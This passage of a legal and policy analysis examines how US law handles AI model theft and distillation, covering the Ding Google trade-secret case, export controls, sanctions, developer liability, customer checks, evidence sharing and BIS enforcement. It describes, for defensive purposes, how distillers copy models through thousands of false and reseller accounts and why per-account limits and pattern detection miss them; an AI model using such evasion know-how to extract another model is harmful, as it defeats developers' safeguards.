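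In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts against former Google engineer Ding but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to any official (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

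On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) reports a fine of $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

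The sentence was short, but the statute allowed up to ten years for each theft count. In another insider case, the Department of Justice won a 46-month sentence on a single count against Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer and stole technology for detecting missile launches. Trade-secret law can therefore support a much heavier sentence when the secrets have an obvious military use.

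### What an export charge would have added

An export charge carries up to 20 years in prison. For that charge, prosecutors wouldn't have had to prove that anyone in the Chinese government benefited, so the judge's reason for acquitting Ding of espionage wouldn't have mattered. They also wouldn't have had to prove that the files were trade secrets, which Ding's lawyers disputed.

But to convict him on an export charge, prosecutors would have had to prove that he exported something. His lawyer told the jury that he "never transferred" the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). That is a weak defence against a theft charge, because taking the files is enough, but a much stronger one against an export charge. The indictment doesn't give the location of the servers behind his cloud accounts. The uploads he made from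 China in December 2023 look most like an export, since he must have had access to the files there.

Prosecutors would also have had to show that the files needed a licence. BIS began its broad restrictions on advanced AI chips and related technology for China in October 2022, when Ding had already been uploading for almost five months. Experts would have had to classify the documents one by one. The defence could also have asked whether Google had needed a licence to show them to Ding, a Chinese national, in California, which under the deemed-export rule would depend on whether he was a permanent resident.

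If Ding had instead taken Gemini's weights in December 2026, the export charge would probably fail, because most closed weights no longer have their own export control and Zhisuan doesn't appear to be on the Entity List. The trade-secret charge would be as strong as before.

As of early December 2026, no export prosecution over model weights or AI software seems to be public. The export cases that mention AI are about chips and servers.

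### Proving a case against the Beijing laboratory

To charge the hypothetical Beijing laboratory with an export offence for distilling an American model through thousands of false accounts, prosecutors would first need to know who used the accounts. Google could identify Ding from his login, badge and signature, but an AI developer may have only a reseller's payment card and prompts that resemble a laboratory's work. According to IAPS, about 20,000 of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report belonged to one proxy network. When a reseller mixes its customers' traffic, it is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt which customer sent which prompt.

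Request data that matches a researcher's public profile may give the End-User Review Committee reasonable cause to add his employer to the Entity List. Convicting the researcher would be harder, because prosecutors would have to rule out that someone else used the account. They would also need the developer to produce its logs and let the defence question its staff, which could reveal how it detects distillation.

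Even after identifying the user, prosecutors would need a controlled item, and most of the model's answers wouldn't qualify. They could search several million answers for the few that contain controlled technology, but a conviction over those few would punish the export of that technology rather than distillation.

Prosecutors would then have to establish who made the export. Under the EAR, the exporter is normally the person in the United States who controls the sending, which here is the developer. Prosecutors could argue that the laboratory caused the export by lying about its identity. ECRA forbids causing a violation, and false names are good evidence of a guilty mind. But this argument works only if the developer's answer was itself a violation.

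Even if all of this succeeded, the defendants would still be in Beijing, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026) notes more generally that lawsuits and prosecutions for trade-secret theft often fail against people overseas.

The US can impose sanctions even if the defendant never appears in court. In October 2026 the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act to sanction Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan), and three related funds and holding entities. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions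 "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

The sanctions could hurt MiraclePlus more than Ding's start-up, because an investment firm may want American money. They also give other Chinese investors a reason to ask where a founder got his technology. But the government had a jury's verdict on the theft before it acted. The Act's first targets, in February, were Operation Zero (a Russian broker of stolen secrets), its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates (King &amp; Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). Neither case tested whether answers sold to a customer can be trade secrets.

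### When the victim is the exporter

If BIS required a licence before a model could answer users in China, the developer would be making an unlicensed export each time its model answered the Beijing laboratory. Commerce can impose civil penalties on an exporter even if it didn't know it was breaking the rules. At the maximum of $374,474 per violation, Anthropic could face almost $4.9 trillion in penalties for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude.

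BIS would never seek such a sum, but its 2016 assurance that hacking victims aren't liable doesn't clearly cover distillation. A hacked company never meant to send the stolen file. In distillation, the developer's servers answer each prompt as intended, and the developer is deceived only about the customer.

The developer's legal position gets worse once it becomes suspicious. Anthropic identified MiniMax partly by watching its campaign while it was running. If the answers had needed a licence, a developer that kept watching would have been exporting with knowledge of the likely recipient. Its lawyers would tell it to close the accounts at once, and it would lose the evidence it could have gathered by watching. They might also advise against publishing the number of exchanges, since each one would be a violation by the developer.

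Without a safe harbour, a control on API access would discourage developers from reporting distillation, and the government relies on those reports to learn about it. BIS could write a safe harbour into any such rule, so that a developer that carried out specified checks and reported what it found would not be liable for customers who deceived it.

### What a provider can check

In 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested in *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* that policymakers encourage or require AI developers and cloud companies to strengthen their customer checks. President Biden had tried to do much the same in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

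| Check | What it can show | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether a real person or company opened the account | The named person may be acting for someone else |
| Payment | Whether many accounts share a source of money | A reseller pays for all its customers |
| Location | Whether a connection comes from a barred country | The traffic may pass through another country |
| Company ownership | Whether a customer has a Chinese parent | Records may name only a nominal owner |
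| Patterns of use | Whether accounts work together on the same narrow skills | Large honest customers can look similar |

A usage limit on each account would catch very little. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each. Those that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 in six weeks, or 27 a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. The developer has to work out that the accounts belong together, and shared payment details or timing are more useful for that than volume.

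Identity checks at sign-up would make distillation slower and more expensive, even if many of the names given were false. Someone who needs 25,000 accounts would have to find 25,000 people or companies willing to lend their names, instead of inventing names.

Resellers and cloud platforms weaken all these checks. When a developer sells its model through a cloud company, the cloud company may hold the customer's records, and the customer may have built the model into a product with thousands of users. After the June order against Anthropic, Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that managed services and other platforms might keep routing requests to a suspended model without the businesses knowing. If honest companies have trouble tracing which model their software uses, the developer will have at least as much trouble tracing who is using its model.

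Pattern detection also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and its system catches 80 per cent of the fraudulent ones but wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It will flag 20,000 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged accounts will be honest. Closing every flagged account automatically would cut off businesses that depend on the model, but reviewing them by hand would give the distillers more time.

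Document checks intrude on honest users' privacy, and some of those users may not have suitable documents. The developer also has to hold a large store of passport copies, which could be stolen. Nationality is harder to check than identity, since a driving licence or a company email address doesn't show nationality. This is why Anthropic shut down two models for everyone in June. Checking only large customers, resellers and groups of linked accounts would spare most people, and would fit what is known about the campaigns better than a nationality rule.

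### Sharing evidence between companies

The leading developers already share technical signs of distillation with one another, but IAPS describes this sharing as ad hoc. It wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a permanent framework with confidential channels and minimum standards for controlling access, detecting distillation and responding to it. Smaller developers, cloud platforms and companies that resell access to several models would gain most, since they often lack the expertise to detect distillation. Distillers could also turn to them if the largest developers improve their defences.

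Antitrust law is a greater obstacle to some kinds of sharing than to others. Anthropic telling OpenAI that one payment card is linked to 500 false accounts seems unlikely to harm customers. But if the two companies agree to refuse service to a particular reseller, they may be boycotting a business that competes with them for sales. A sensible arrangement would let them share evidence but leave each company to decide separately how to respond.

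Privacy law matters most for prompts, which can contain a customer's source code, medical details or legal problems. The Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services can voluntarily disclose about their customers' communications, especially to the government. It has an exception for protecting the provider's rights and property, but it isn't clear how far that exception, or the Act itself, applies to AI developers. Companies can avoid much of the problem by sharing payment and network data but not prompts. That data would help connect the accounts, though the prompts are often the best evidence of what the customer was trying to copy.

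Huizenga's bill would give companies a confidential channel to the Commerce Department, but it wouldn't remove these barriers. IAPS notes that any changes must preserve competition, which is a fair concern because the companies exchanging warnings are the largest in the market.

### BIS's agents and the chip cases

The government would also need people to act on the evidence. BIS has its own agents who investigate export violations, and it sends export control officers abroad to check on foreign customers. Its budget and overseas staff have grown quickly.

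| | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS budget for the fiscal year | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Export control officers abroad | 12 | 25 | More than 65 |

The 2025 budget follows from figures in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), and the later budgets come from Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives the first count of officers, and Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives the other two. Congress gave BIS much less for 2026 than the $303 million it requested, so the 2027 request does not indicate how much BIS will receive.

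*The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, an undated article by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put BIS's whole enforcement staff at 247. For 2027 BIS wants 290 more agents, which would more than double that number. It also wants 38 engineers who could decide whether an item needs a licence and testify in criminal trials, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The engineers might matter more for model theft, because once an agent finds a stolen file, a prosecutor still needs someone to explain to a jury what it is and why it was controlled.

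CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found that fines were rising while BIS's training and outreach to help exporters comply had slowed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that penalties had been "anemic" before the Trump administration (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Higher fines can deter a careless chip distributor, but they do less for an AI developer that wants to comply and can't tell whether a model's answer counts as an export.

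The chip cases show what the government can do when the law is clear and the goods are physical:

- In November 2025 the Department of Justice announced charges against a group that had allegedly lied about where it was sending Nvidia chips and received over $3.89 million from China. Prosecutors sought the forfeiture of 50 H200s.
- In March 2026 the Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers to buyers in China.
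- In October 2026 the FBI's parent department announced the arrest of a technology company's owner near Los Angeles, in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

Prosecutors could bring these serious cases because servers have serial numbers, invoices and shipping records. Everyone in the trade knows that the best chips need a licence for China, and the defendants did at least some of their business in the United States. BIS agents in Dallas worked with the FBI and customs investigators on another smuggling network.

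If the charges are true, smugglers moved or arranged to move billions of dollars' worth of heavy equipment before anyone stopped them, and nobody knows how much the agents missed. Model weights, by contrast, fit on a drive, and the answers a distiller collects arrive as ordinary internet traffic. Agents who seize 50 chips keep them from the buyer, but seizing a drive achieves little if the thief has already sent a copy to Beijing.

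### Hacking, trade-secret and contract law

Three other bodies of law cover much of the same conduct, and none of them depends on whether an answer is an export.

| Law | Stolen weights | Distillation through false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Strong, because developers keep weights secret | Uncertain, because developers sell the answers |
| Computer-fraud law | Strong against an intruder, weak against an insider with permission | Plausible, especially if a banned customer returns under a false name |
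| Contract law | Strong against an employee who signed a confidentiality agreement | The breach is usually clear, but the remedy is poor |

Federal trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so a developer could use it against a laboratory that opened false accounts. But the law allows reverse engineering, in which someone who lawfully buys a product studies it to learn how it works. The laboratory would argue that distillation is reverse engineering. The developer could reply that the laboratory didn't buy access lawfully, since it lied to get it. The developer's argument seems better, but the developer must still identify a secret that the model's answers revealed.

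The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer without permission, or enter parts of it that are closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that misusing information one is allowed to see isn't enough. The Act therefore probably can't be used against someone like Ding, whose job gave him access to the files. The ruling also makes a breach of the terms of service a weak basis for a charge by itself. A charge would be stronger against a laboratory that a developer has banned by name and that returns under another name, because it had no permission to enter at all.

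A contract claim is the simplest to state, because the customer promised not to train a competing model and then trained one. However, if the laboratory bought its access from a reseller, only the reseller may have agreed to the terms. The developer would also struggle to quantify its losses, and a Chinese court might not enforce an American judgment.

All three laws work better against a reseller than against the laboratory. A reseller that opens thousands of accounts under invented names has lied to the developer for money, regardless of who its customers are or how they use the answers. It may operate in a country such as Singapore, which has an extradition treaty with the United States, and it has payment records that could identify the laboratory. One network held five sixths of the accounts in Anthropic's February report, so prosecutors could disrupt a lot of distillation with a single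 case.
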